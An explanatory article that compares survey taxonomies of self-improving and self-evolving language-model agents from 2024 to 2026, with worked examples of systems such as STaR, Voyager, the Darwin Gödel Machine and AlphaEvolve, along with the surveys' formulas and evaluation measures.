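# Survey taxonomies of self-evolving and self-improving AI agents, 2024 to 2026

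## What a self-improving agent is and what can change in it

A self-improving AI agent is a system, built around a large language model, that uses the results of its own work to change itself so that it does better on later work. Many researchers use "self-evolving agent" to mean much the same thing. Since 2024, researchers have published surveys that sort these agents by what changes in them, when it changes and what drives the change.

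### The parts of an agent

The foundation model is the large neural network at the agent's core, usually a language model such as GPT-4 or Claude. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters set by training. Only further training changes them, so even a long conversation with the model leaves them the same.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a foundation model that only answers a single question. In an agent, the model works in a loop, where it observes the current state, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a program, observes the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

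The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this loop possible. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into prompts (the standing instructions), memory, tools, and control logic (the code that decides what runs when). Many 2026 papers call the scaffold a "harness". It consists largely of ordinary text and code, so both people and the agent can read and edit it. The model's weights can't be corrected line by line, and changing them takes a training run, with data and a lot of computing power. The paper describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as more expensive and more stable.

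### One failed test, four responses

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent edits a function that reads dates and runs the company's tests, and one fails. The function read 3/4/2026 as the 4th of March, but the customer is French and meant the 3rd of April. Four things could happen next.

The agent could revise its answer. It reads the error message, corrects the function and reruns the test, which now passes. This improves the billing software but doesn't change the agent, which may well make the same mistake if it starts afresh on a similar task.

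The agent could instead write itself a rule, such as "check the customer's country before reading a date", in a notes file that the scaffold loads at the start of every task. It will then behave differently on later tasks without any change to its weights.

The agent could also add a tool by writing a small program that works out which date format a customer uses and putting it on the list of tools the agent can call from then on.

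Finally, the developers could retrain the model on the failed attempt, the successful one, and thousands of others, so that its weights shift towards the behaviour that passed.

The update signal is the information that drives a change. In the billing case, it is the error message and the record of what the agent tried. The evaluator decides whether one version is better than another. Here it is the test suite, but in other systems it can be a proof checker, a second model acting as judge, or a person. A change can have an update signal without being evaluated. The agent's rule about dates came from a failed test, but no test has checked the rule itself, which might slow the agent down on every task that doesn't involve dates. Unless somebody compares the agent with and without the rule, the scaffold will keep it even if it is bad.

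A persistent change is one that still affects the agent's behaviour after the current task has ended. Only the last three responses make such a change. Chen and colleagues distinguish three grades of persistence: revised outputs are lost when the episode ends, weight updates that a system makes while answering a user last for a session, and scaffold changes accumulate indefinitely.

Surveys disagree about how much persistence matters. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes a lasting effect on behaviour among its conditions for self-evolution, but applies that condition loosely to include early work. Ren and colleagues also require a durable change. Chen and colleagues also count a system that produces a better version of its own output as self-improving, so the agent that only fixed its function would qualify.

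### Five systems

The survey literature relies on a few well-known systems as examples. The five described here date from 2022 to 2025. Their scores are out of date because newer models have long since overtaken the ones they ran on, but a classification still has to account for their mechanisms.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) is the first of the four responses, done without a test suite. A model writes a draft, then is prompted to criticise it and to rewrite it in light of the criticism, for up to four rounds. The prompt includes the earlier drafts and criticisms, but nothing is kept after the task ends. Across seven kinds of task, scores were about 20 percentage points higher on average than when the same models answered once. In mathematics they barely rose (GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%) because the models could not find their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback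 on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain was 5% or more. According to later work by Chen and colleagues, language models without external feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and almost every newer system ties the criticism to some outside check.

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is a form of retraining. It starts with a model of 6 billion parameters and a set of questions with known answers. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and the method keeps only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Training on the collected reasoning yields a better model, which produces the next collection, and the cycle repeats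 until the scores level off. In March 2022, STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that had been trained to give answers directly. The evaluator is an answer key that covers only the final choice, so bad reasoning that reaches the right option by chance also goes into the training data. STaR is not an agent in the strict sense, since the model uses no tools and doesn't act on anything.

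*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) describes an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft and stores what it learns as code. GPT-4 proposes a task suited to the agent's current possessions and surroundings, then writes a program to carry it out. Error messages and messages from the game go back into the prompt for another try. Once a second instance of GPT-4 judges that the task is done, the agent adds the program to a skill library, from which it retrieves the five most relevant skills for each new task. GPT-4's weights never change. Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. The skills also carried over to a new world, where the agent solved four unfamiliar tasks in every attempt. There, the library mainly made the agent faster. Without it, the same agent still solved three of the four tasks every time, but needed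 26 to 30 rounds on average, compared with 18 to 21 for the full version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. A run starts from one simple coding agent. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores below its parent. (The ancestry of the best agent included two such dips.) In May 2025, after 80 rounds and about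 two weeks of running, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from changes to the scaffold, since the model's weights stayed frozen. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed, a limit that some other systems have dropped. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) gives Hyperagents and Gödel Agent as examples of systems that can also edit their procedure for making modifications.

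AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves programs that users supply. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns a score. Gemini models read earlier programs and their scores and propose edits, the evaluator runs each edited program, and a database stores the results for use in later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evolutionary process as having two components, a generator and an evaluator. In *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported the system's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. The system handles only problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, which suits mathematics and computing better than laboratory science.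 In 2026 Laurynas Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, announced its general release on Google Cloud. AlphaEvolve mainly improves the user's program, although it can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, so whether it is a self-improving agent depends on what one counts as part of the "self".

### When improvement compounds

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine able to surpass any person at every intellectual activity would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for this runaway process. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also increases the ability to improve further.

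Most self-improvement is not recursive in this sense. The billing agent's rule makes it better at handling dates but not at writing rules. Improving a file-editing tool would be recursive for an agent that changes itself by editing files, because the agent would use the better tool to make its next change. The Darwin Gödel Machine made this kind of improvement. Its original tool could only show or replace whole files, while a later version could show selected lines and replace a single passage.

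To test whether such changes fed back into the search, Zhang and colleagues reran it with the original agent making every modification. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off, and the full system finished ahead on both benchmarks. This is evidence of compounding, though on a small scale, with 80 rounds, one kind of task, and a fixed underlying model. The design also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that an agent with a higher score on coding benchmarks is better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a coding agent, since modifying itself is a coding task, but it would be much less so for an agent that books travel.

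AlphaEvolve's self-improvement loop is slower and less direct. It improved code that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve depends on, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and estimated that they took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### Why the field needed surveys

One reason is the number of papers. In the core set that Chen and colleagues gathered, it grew from fewer than ten per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their search favoured recent work, which probably exaggerates the growth somewhat.

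The larger reason is the vocabulary. Researchers were describing their systems with the terms self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-train, self-evolve and self-verify, and Chen and colleagues complain that this terminology "has proliferated faster than its concepts". The term "self-improving" covers both a model that fixes an error in its own draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Ren and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where closely related ideas have different names, such as self-correction, meta-prompting and self-play, so readers miss how similar the mechanisms are.

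The labels are confusing partly because they describe different aspects of a system. Self-reward describes where the update signal comes from: a model scores its own outputs and then trains on the scores. Self-play describes where the tasks come from, since the model makes up its own problems or opponents. Self-refine describes an activity, and self-evolve means little more than that something changes and stays changed. A single system can therefore fit several labels. Voyager, for example, sets its own tasks, judges its own success, revises its own programs and keeps the ones that work, so three or four of the labels could reasonably apply to it.

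## Surveys of self-evolving language models in 2024

*A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, April 2024) works around the overlapping labels by sorting the steps of self-improvement instead of whole systems. It describes a repeating cycle in which a language model gathers experience, refines it, learns from it and is tested, and it records what each published method does at each step. STaR, for example, combines written reasoning, correction and an update to the weights.

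The survey starts from the concern that human teaching is expensive and may limit what a model can learn. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so adding more real-world text seemed a weak plan. The hope was that language models could follow AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned by playing against itself and needed no labelled data. The comparison slightly overstates the similarity, because the rules of chess settle who has won, whereas many language tasks have no equivalent way to judge the result. Much of the survey covers substitutes for such rules.

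### One round of the cycle

Each round, numbered *t*, starts with an objective *E*, which pairs an ability *A* with a direction *D*. In "improve reasoning accuracy", reasoning is the ability and better accuracy is the direction. *M* is the model, and *ENV* is the environment, meaning anything outside the model that responds to it, such as a code interpreter. Each *f* is the method used at one step. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

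| Step | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set an objective | $E^t = (A^t, D^t)$ | Mathematics, higher accuracy |
| Find tasks | $T^t = f^T(E^t, M^t)$ | The model picks 1,000 problems from a bank with known answers |
| Attempt them | $Y^t = f^Y(T^t, E^t, M^t)$ | It writes 1,000 worked solutions |
| Get feedback | $F^t = f^F(T^t, Y^t, E^t, M^t; ENV)$ | A program checks the final answers: 400 are right and 600 wrong |
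| Refine | $\tilde{T}^t, \tilde{Y}^t = f^R(T^t, Y^t, F^t, E^t, M^t)$ | Filtering keeps the 400 problems with right answers, and their solutions |
| Update | $M^{t+1} = f^U(\tilde{T}^t, \tilde{Y}^t, E^t, M^t)$ | One round of retraining on those 400 |
| Evaluate | $E^{t+1}, S^t = f^E(M^t, E^t, ENV)$ | On 200 new problems the score *S* rises from 40% to 46%. Geometry is weakest, so it becomes the next objective |

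In the last formula, *M* is the model that has just finished its update.

The model can retry the 600 failures with the correct answer as a hint, as in STaR. If it produces reasoning that reaches that answer for 100 of them, the training set grows to 500.

Feedback reaches the model only through refinement, since *F* does not appear in the update formula. Suppose 50 of the 400 solutions reached the right answer by bad reasoning, as can happen in STaR. Once they pass the filter, nothing later in the round removes them. The test might show a problem, but only after the weights have changed.

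### Abilities and directions

Tao and colleagues divide the abilities into two groups. The first, for language models in general, covers instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, coding, role-play and other language tasks. The second, for agents, covers planning, tool use, embodied control (moving a robot or a simulated body) and communication.

The survey gives four directions as examples: better performance, adaptation to feedback, a larger knowledge base, and a combined category for safety, ethics and reduced bias. These overlap because adapting to feedback is also a way to reach the other goals. A method that trains a model to follow people's preferences, for example, could fit several of them. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that existing objectives cover only a small fraction of what people want from these models. They suggest breaking broad abilities such as tool use into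 smaller ones and working on each separately.

### From tasks to refined experience

The invented round drew its problems from an existing bank, an approach Tao and colleagues call selective task evolution. The model can also produce new tasks. Knowledge-based methods derive them from outside material, as SciGLM does with scientific texts. Knowledge-free methods rely on the model alone, as when Self-Instruct prompts it to write new instructions. Outside material helps keep the facts in a task valid, but people have to gather it. A model working alone can produce more varied tasks with less effort.

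The survey sorts attempted solutions by whether the method wants good ones or bad ones. It lists four ways to get good solutions:

- Rationale-based methods have the model write out its reasoning.
- Interactive methods let it act and see what happens, for example by running its code.
- In self-play, copies of the model take different roles, such as two sides of a conversation.
- Grounded methods give it rules or records of past experience to follow.

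Bad solutions are useful because a model can learn by comparing them with good ones. Contrastive methods compare several solutions to the same task. For example, the training method SPIN treats the current model's answers as bad examples and the reference answers in its training data as good ones. Perturbative methods provoke bad behaviour on purpose. RLCD does this by creating a positive and a negative version of an instruction and collecting a response to each.

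These categories describe parts of a method, so one method can fall under several. The survey classifies ETO, which trains agents through trial and error, as rationale-based, interactive and contrastive. The scheme is therefore better for describing methods than for sorting each into a single category.

Feedback comes either from the model, as a score or a written critique, or from the environment, which includes code interpreters, tools, a robot's surroundings and other agents. The scheme does not rank the two sources, though they are not equally reliable. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey published two months later, lists reliable external feedback among the conditions under which self-correction works.

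Refinement then filters or corrects the experience. Some filters use an outside measure, such as the answer key in the example. Others use the model's own consistency, keeping the answer it gives most often when asked the same question several times. This needs no answer key, but it lets through any mistake the model makes every time. Correction can follow a critique, as in Self-Refine, or happen without one, as when STaR supplies the right answer. In this scheme, Self-Refine covers only part of a cycle because its corrections don't lead to a lasting update.

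### Updating weights or context

The survey's most durable distinction is between in-weight updates, which retrain the model, and in-context updates, which change the information it receives while working.

The main difficulty with retraining is catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. A model that trains only on the 400 mathematics solutions might get worse at writing letters. Replay methods mix earlier training examples, or synthetic ones from the model itself, into the new data. Regularization methods limit how much the model's behaviour can change. InstructGPT's training, for instance, included a penalty that grew as the new model's output probabilities diverged from the old model's.

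Some architecture-based methods add parameters to a model, and others combine the weights of several models. LoRA, for example, adds small matrices to the network and trains only those. Tao and colleagues use "architecture" to mean the parameters of the neural network, while later surveys often use it for the way an agent's parts fit together.

In-context updates change either an external memory, which the model consults as needed, or a working memory of current states and beliefs. External memory can hold raw experience, such as past questions and answers, or rules the model has drawn from it. The operations are inserting an item, reflecting on several items to form a general rule, and forgetting. MemoryBank, a memory system for conversation, does all three and uses a forgetting curve based on when each item was inserted. The billing agent's note about French dates would be an in-context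 update because the agent reflects on a failure and inserts a rule into external memory.

The update formula turns $M^t$ into $M^{t+1}$ in both cases, even though adding a note doesn't change the network. The formula covers memory only if *M* means the model together with its notes, but elsewhere in the survey *M* usually means the model alone.

Evaluation gets the least attention. Quantitative evaluation produces scores, increasingly with a second language model as judge, and qualitative evaluation is used to explain failures. Tao and colleagues call the area underexplored, particularly the diagnosis of a model's overall weaknesses rather than errors in single answers. This gap is a problem because the cycle's next objective is supposed to come from that diagnosis.

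### Who designs the loop

In practice, a person usually chooses the objective, so Tao and colleagues propose three levels of autonomy. They write each level as a function that produces an improved model, $\tilde{M}$, and people supply fewer of the function's inputs at each successive level.

| Level | Formula | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $\tilde{M} = Evol^L(M, E, f, ENV)$ | A fixed objective and the method for every step |
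| Medium | $\tilde{M} = Evol^M(M, E, ENV)$ | A fixed objective |
| High | $\tilde{M} = Evol^H(M, ENV)$ | Neither |

At the high level, the model finds its own weaknesses, sets its own objectives and builds the methods to pursue them. Tao and colleagues placed most existing work at the low level. They saw this as a practical obstacle because experts would have to design a new pipeline for each objective.

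Gao and colleagues later described a similar range, from "proto-evolution", such as repeated bootstrapping, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and reconfigures itself without help. Tao's levels depend on who designed the process, while the degree of loop closure, one of the two axes Chen and colleagues used in 2026, depends on whether people review improvements. STaR can run from start to finish without anyone reviewing its output and still be at Tao's low level, because researchers designed every step.

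The notation also cannot represent a method that improves from round to round, because the objective, the tasks and the model all carry a round number but the *f*s do not. By contrast, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the improver its own version number, so it can change along with whatever it is improving. Tao's high level, where the model designs its own methods, comes close to this idea, but a model could design a method once and keep using it unchanged.

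### When the gains run out

In 2024 the cycle usually stalled. Tao and colleagues cite studies in which methods struggled to improve after more than three rounds. One possible explanation is that the model's ability to judge answers had not kept up with the objective. If the model gets better at solving problems but no better at spotting errors, training on the answers it selects will eventually improve it very little. Tao and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

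Another problem, reported by several studies in the survey, is that models trained repeatedly on synthetic output lose quality and variety. The loss of rare cases in particular is called "model collapse". Mixing in real data can limit how much errors accumulate, but filtering doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the invented round, the 400 solutions that pass the filter come from problems the model could already solve, so filtering may favour easy problems over the hard ones the model most needs.

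Some later methods give the model more control over the problems it trains on. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, which generates reasoning tasks and verifies them by running code, and R-Zero, which alternates between training a Challenger to set problems and a Solver to answer them. Absolute Zero fits the 2024 cycle easily, but R-Zero is harder to write in Tao's notation, where a single *M* both finds and solves the tasks.

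### Tools, control code and groups of agents

In Tao's survey, the model improves by going through a training cycle. It can learn to use tools and get feedback from them, but the tools themselves stay the same. The survey therefore has no separate category for the date-format program that the billing agent wrote for itself, or for Voyager's library of programs. Tao and colleagues don't discuss Voyager, although it came out eleven months before their survey. Classifying such a library as external memory would miss the difference between a note the model reads and a program it runs.

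The scheme has no category for control code either. It includes feedback between agents and treats communication as an ability they can improve, but it doesn't cover changes in how many agents there are or which of them exchange messages. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, treat prompts, tools, workflows and communication between agents as parts that can each change.

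The clearest misfit is Promptbreeder, a 2023 method that rewrites both prompts and the instructions it uses to rewrite them. Rewriting those instructions is close to recursive self-improvement, but Tao and colleagues discuss Promptbreeder as a way for a model to generate more diverse tasks.

Later surveys have criticised this focus on the model, with mixed accuracy. Gao and colleagues group Tao's survey with work on "isolated components" and describe it as a study of language models rather than agents. Tao's survey does take the language model as its unit of analysis, but it also includes a separate group of agent methods and four agent abilities. It treats agents mostly as models learning agent skills.

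Ren and colleagues describe the subject of Tao and colleagues' survey as the autonomous learning of "static LLMs", which is odd because the survey is about models that update themselves. Their comparison table is more accurate. It lists feedback signals and evaluation as primary concerns of the survey, and the formulation of agents and the question of which part changes as secondary. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe the survey more narrowly, as covering changes in the model through self-training and reinforcement learning. That omits the in-context half of the updating step, where Tao and colleagues compare eight systems for external memory.

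Surveys nevertheless continued to use the model-centred cycle. *Breaking the Reasoning Barrier*, by He, Li and colleagues, divides research on reasoning into data evolution, model evolution and self-evolution. Yang and colleagues divide the process into data acquisition, data selection, model optimization and inference refinement, which improves answers without changing the parameters. In their scheme, evaluation runs throughout the process instead of only at the end, so it could catch the 50 badly reasoned solutions before training.

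Researchers also still distinguish changes to a model's weights from changes outside them. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (2026) cites Tao's survey when describing self-evolving agents and separates updates to the model from updates to external parts, which now include tools and skills as well as memory. *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) makes a similar distinction based on where an agent stores its experience, and reports that storing or retrieving more knowledge did little to improve success. It also warns that a model too weak to interpret feedback can save misleading lessons, so the quality of an in-context update still depends on the weights.

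## The first surveys of whole agents in 2025

In July 2025, Gao and colleagues released a survey that sorts methods by the part of the agent they change. Its categories include tools and control code, which had no category in Tao and colleagues' scheme. They described it as the first systematic survey of self-evolving agents. In August, Fang and colleagues released a survey of much the same research and mentioned the earlier one as concurrent work. The two groups largely agree on which parts of an agent can change, but they model the change differently. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that works through a series of tasks and carries something over from each, while Fang and colleagues describe an optimiser that searches for the agent configuration that performs best on a given task.

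### An agent that changes between tasks

Gao and colleagues write an agent system as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

Π (capital pi) is the whole system, either one agent or a team. Γ (gamma) is the architecture, meaning the control code that decides which step comes next or, in a team, how the agents work together. The architecture consists of numbered nodes. Each node *i* has a model ψ (psi), a context *C* containing its prompt and memory, and a set of tools *W*. The weights are in ψ, and Γ, *C* and *W* make up the scaffold.

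Unlike Tao and colleagues' formula, this notation treats notes and weights equally. A node's policy, the rule that turns its observations into its next action, depends on both the model and the context, so adding a note changes the policy just as retraining does.

A task combines a goal with an environment, which includes the user and whatever the agent acts on, such as a Linux command line. The agent usually sees only part of the environment. Its work leaves a trajectory τ (tau), the sequence of observations and actions, and earns feedback *r*, which can be a number or a piece of text and can come from the environment or from the agent's own judgement. A self-evolving strategy *f* turns the old agent, the trajectory and the feedback into a new agent:

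$$\Pi' = f(\Pi, \tau, r) = (\Gamma', \{\psi'_i\}, \{C'_i\}, \{W'_i\})$$

Any of the four parts may differ afterwards, but none has to. Over a series of tasks numbered from 0 to *n*, the aim is to find the strategy with the highest total score:

$$\max_f \sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_j$ is the *j*th task, and $\Pi_j$ is the agent at the start of that task. The utility *U* scores the agent on the task and can reflect speed and robustness as well as accuracy. The strategy *f* has no index, so it stays the same across tasks.

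Suppose the billing agent handles four invoices in turn and scores 1 for each date it reads correctly and 0 for each it gets wrong. It starts with an empty notes file and reads every date with the month first. The first invoice comes from a French customer, so the agent gets the date wrong. The trajectory records the files it opened and the code it wrote, and the feedback is an error message. *f* has the model read both and add a note to check the customer's country before reading a date. The new agent has the same architecture, model and tools as the old one, and only the memory within *C* has changed.

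| Invoice | Customer | Agent that never changes | Agent that writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | French | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | American | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | French | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | German | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

The strategy gets no credit for the first invoice, because the agent processed it before the update. The formula also doesn't require each version of the agent to be better than the last. A strategy can include a bad rule for a few invoices if what the agent learns from it improves later scores enough to make up for the loss before the series ends.

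A rising score doesn't prove that the agent improved, though, because the scores come from different tasks and later tasks may be easier. Checking this requires a comparison like the third column, where an agent that never changes does the same invoices, and the formula doesn't include one. The formula also allows only one update per task, so it can't represent changes the agent makes partway through a task, even though these make up half of the survey's scheme for timing.

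### What changes, when, how and where

The first dimension, what changes, follows the four symbols. The category for models covers methods such as the Self-Challenging Agent, in which one model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them, then trains on its successful solutions. The category also has an "experience" subdivision, which includes Reflexion, where an agent writes criticisms of its failed attempts and reads them before trying again, and AdaPlanner, which revises its plan as it goes. Neither method changes the model's weights, and a later table in the survey lists "context" as the part both update. The subdivision seems to group methods by where their lessons come from rather than by which part changes.

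Context covers prompts and memory. Gao and colleagues consider the two terms mostly interchangeable, since both describe text given to the model, but treat them as different problems. Prompt optimisation deals with how to word instructions, while memory evolution deals with what to store, forget and retrieve. For example, Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and decides whether to add each one, merge it with an older fact, or delete an older fact that it contradicts. Agent Workflow Memory stores sequences of steps that worked, so the agent can reuse them without planning them again.

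Tools finally get their own category, divided into creating them, refining them and choosing among them. The billing agent's date-format program belongs here. Refinement can mean debugging a tool or improving its documentation, because an agent can misuse a good tool if the description is unclear. Choosing becomes a problem once a library grows to hundreds or thousands of tools. The ToolGen system gives every tool its own token in the model's vocabulary, so the model picks a tool the same way it picks its next word.

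Architecture is the widest category. AFlow builds workflows out of reusable steps and uses tree search to explore the possible arrangements. Testing every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Agentic Predictor trains a model to estimate how well a workflow will do without running it. MemEvolve adds information to an agent's memory and also redesigns how the memory system encodes, stores and retrieves it. The category also includes ReMA, which uses reinforcement learning to train one agent that plans the reasoning and another that carries it out. ReMA changes the agents' learned behaviour, and it seems to be under architecture mainly because there are two of them.

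The survey's second dimension is when an agent evolves, either during a task ("intra-test-time") or between tasks ("inter-test-time"). The survey combines these with three ways of learning. In-context learning changes the text the model reads, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples, and reinforcement learning trains it on rewards.

| | In-context learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
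|---|---|---|---|
| During a task | AdaPlanner revises its plan when observations don't match its predictions | TT-SI writes a training example similar to a difficult input and briefly updates the weights | LADDER generates variants of a hard problem and trains on them |
| Between tasks | Agent Workflow Memory adds routines from past tasks | SiriuS trains on correct solutions and repaired failures | WebRL turns failed tasks into similar, more manageable ones |

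The grid is useful because it separates timing from mechanism. The table includes agents that retrain while working and agents that take notes afterwards. The bottom row, "Between tasks", is weaker because it combines training on data that people collected in advance, before the agent has had any users, with learning from a task the agent has just finished. Elsewhere the survey uses a separate label, "pre-test time", for most of the methods that retrain a model. The difference matters to anyone running such an agent, since only learning from finished tasks continues after release.

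The third dimension, how, has three families. In reward-based methods, the agent tries something and learns how well it did. The reward can be written criticism, the model's confidence in its own answer, an external signal such as a test result, or an implicit signal that nobody has labelled as a reward. Gao and colleagues class majority voting, which treats a model's most common answer as correct, as an external reward. But every vote comes from the model, and their table lists the feedback source for the same voting methods as internal. A reader using the scheme to find agents with an independent check would therefore get different lists from the text and the table.

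In imitation, the agent reproduces a complete example of success, so it doesn't have to work out from a score what it should have done. In this literature, the example usually comes from the agent's own past successes or from another agent, not from a person. STaR is an imitation method.

Population-based methods keep several versions and let them compete. GENOME does this with language models, combining and mutating their weights without conventional training. EvoMAC applies a similar idea to a team of coding agents. When the team's program fails to compile or fails a test, a separate group of agents identifies the member responsible and changes its prompt or the make-up of the team.

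The survey also places self-play in the third family, even when the "population" is a single model that both sets problems and solves them, though it notes that self-play differs from evolving a large, varied population. One of its examples, R-Few, gives the model that sets the problems a few human examples, because the process can otherwise drift or lose variety.

Gao and colleagues rate the families on how much data they need, with imitation needing the least if its examples are good and populations usually needing the most. These ratings are plausible, but they describe tendencies and are not measurements. It is harder to accept their history, which presents rewards, imitation and populations as successive paradigms, each responding to the limits of the one before. STaR, an imitation method, came out a year before Self-Refine, which they class as reward-based, and they trace evolutionary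 methods back to John Holland's genetic algorithm in the 1970s.

Other distinctions apply across all three families. An agent can learn from stored data or from live interaction, and from its current version's attempts or from those of other versions and other agents. Feedback can cover only the final result or each step. Step-by-step feedback could catch bad reasoning that still reaches the right answer, which STaR misses because it checks only the answer, but this feedback used to require people to label every step. Math-Shepherd avoids this by continuing from each step many times and measuring how often the continuations reach the correct answer.

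The last dimension, "where", separates general assistants from agents for particular fields, including coding, graphical interfaces, finance, medicine and education. It mostly describes what an agent is for, not how it changes. In Agent Hospital, for example, simulated doctors refine their diagnoses by treating thousands of simulated patients, which is learning from practice in a medical setting. The two categories also overlap. Voyager appears under general evolution for its memory and self-set curriculum, and again among the specialised agents because it plays Minecraft.

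### The conditions added in 2026

The 2025 text lists abilities that set self-evolving agents apart, such as active exploration and self-evaluation, but its formula puts no limits on *f*. If an engineer read the agent's log every evening and edited its prompt, those edits would satisfy the equation. Gao and colleagues revised the survey in January 2026 and published it that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under a longer title that names all four dimensions. The revision requires changes to persist, to come from the agent's own experience, and to be autonomous, which excludes the engineer's edits.

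The revision also changes how the survey distinguishes self-evolution from lifelong learning, an older field that studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In the 2025 version, the main contrast was that lifelong learning usually updates only a model's parameters. Because many lifelong-learning methods also store past examples, the revised version adds a distinction based on how the stored material is used. Lifelong learning uses it for further training, while a self-evolving agent uses it to change its behaviour directly while it works.

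This is a better distinction, but the survey doesn't apply it consistently. The revised text says that methods which refine a model through its own data and self-criticism can count as lifelong learning centred on the model. SELF fits that description because it trains a model to criticise and improve its own responses and then trains it on the results, yet the survey still lists SELF as an example of self-evolution between tasks.

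Persistence is the hardest condition to reconcile with the methods the survey includes. Self-Refine keeps nothing after it delivers its final draft. AdaPlanner's revised plan has no use after the task ends, and Gao and colleagues praise such methods because they adapt without permanently changing the model. TT-SI changes the weights but resets them after handling the difficult input. Gao and colleagues apply their conditions loosely to include early work, which would explain the inclusion of Self-Refine but not of TT-SI, which dates from 2025.

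The survey requires changes that make "cumulative self-improvement" possible, and an agent that returns to its starting point after every task can't accumulate improvements. These cases could still count if persistence were measured within the task. A criticism in Self-Refine affects the next draft, and on a job that lasts for days, a revised plan may matter more than a note kept for the next job. But it would be clearer to call changes within a task adaptation, and to call them self-evolution only if the agent keeps them afterward.

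The survey's experience condition is loose. EvoLLM-JP, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to merge several existing models into one specialised model. The algorithm keeps the merged models that score best, which is a form of feedback, but the models don't learn from anything they did as agents. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. The survey distinguishes self-evolving agents from model editing, the targeted correction of facts stored in a model's weights, partly because model editing follows a procedure that its designers fixed in advance. Most methods in the survey's catalogue also follow such a procedure. For example, AFlow's researchers chose both its building blocks and its search method.

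The revised survey describes a range from "proto-evolution", such as a model repeatedly training on its own output, to "strong self-evolution", in which a system diagnoses and reconfigures itself. This range accommodates methods like Self-Instruct, which the revised text describes as groundwork for evolution driven by experience. It accounts less well for whether changes persist. Even proto-evolution makes a lasting change, because a model that trains on its own output keeps its new weights, while Self-Refine does not.

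Most of the other new material is about evaluation. The revision proposes two standard protocols. In the short one, the agent may adapt within a task but loses all updates afterwards. In the long one, changes to the model, prompts, memory and tools all carry over. An agent could therefore score well under the short protocol while failing the survey's own condition of persistence. According to Gao and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of existing benchmarks also reset the agent between tasks.

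For the long protocol, the survey recommends two measures of whether learning something new makes the agent worse at earlier tasks. Both are averages over the old tasks and use $J_{i,t}$, the agent's score on task *i* after it has completed *t* tasks. Backward transfer (BWT) compares the current score on each old task with the score when the agent first finished it. Forgetting (FGT) compares the current score with $B_{i,t}$, the best score since the agent first finished the task.

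$$BWT_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}(J_{i,t} - J_{i,i})$$

$$FGT_t = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i<t}(B_{i,t} - J_{i,t})$$

Suppose an agent scores 60% on its first task, then 70% on the same task after learning a second one, and 65% after learning a third. Its score on the second task stays at 50%. Backward transfer is the average change from each task's first score to its last. The changes are 5 and 0 percentage points, so backward transfer is 2.5 points and later learning has helped overall. Forgetting, the average drop from each task's best score to its last, is also 2.5 points, and a paper that reported only backward transfer would leave out this decline.

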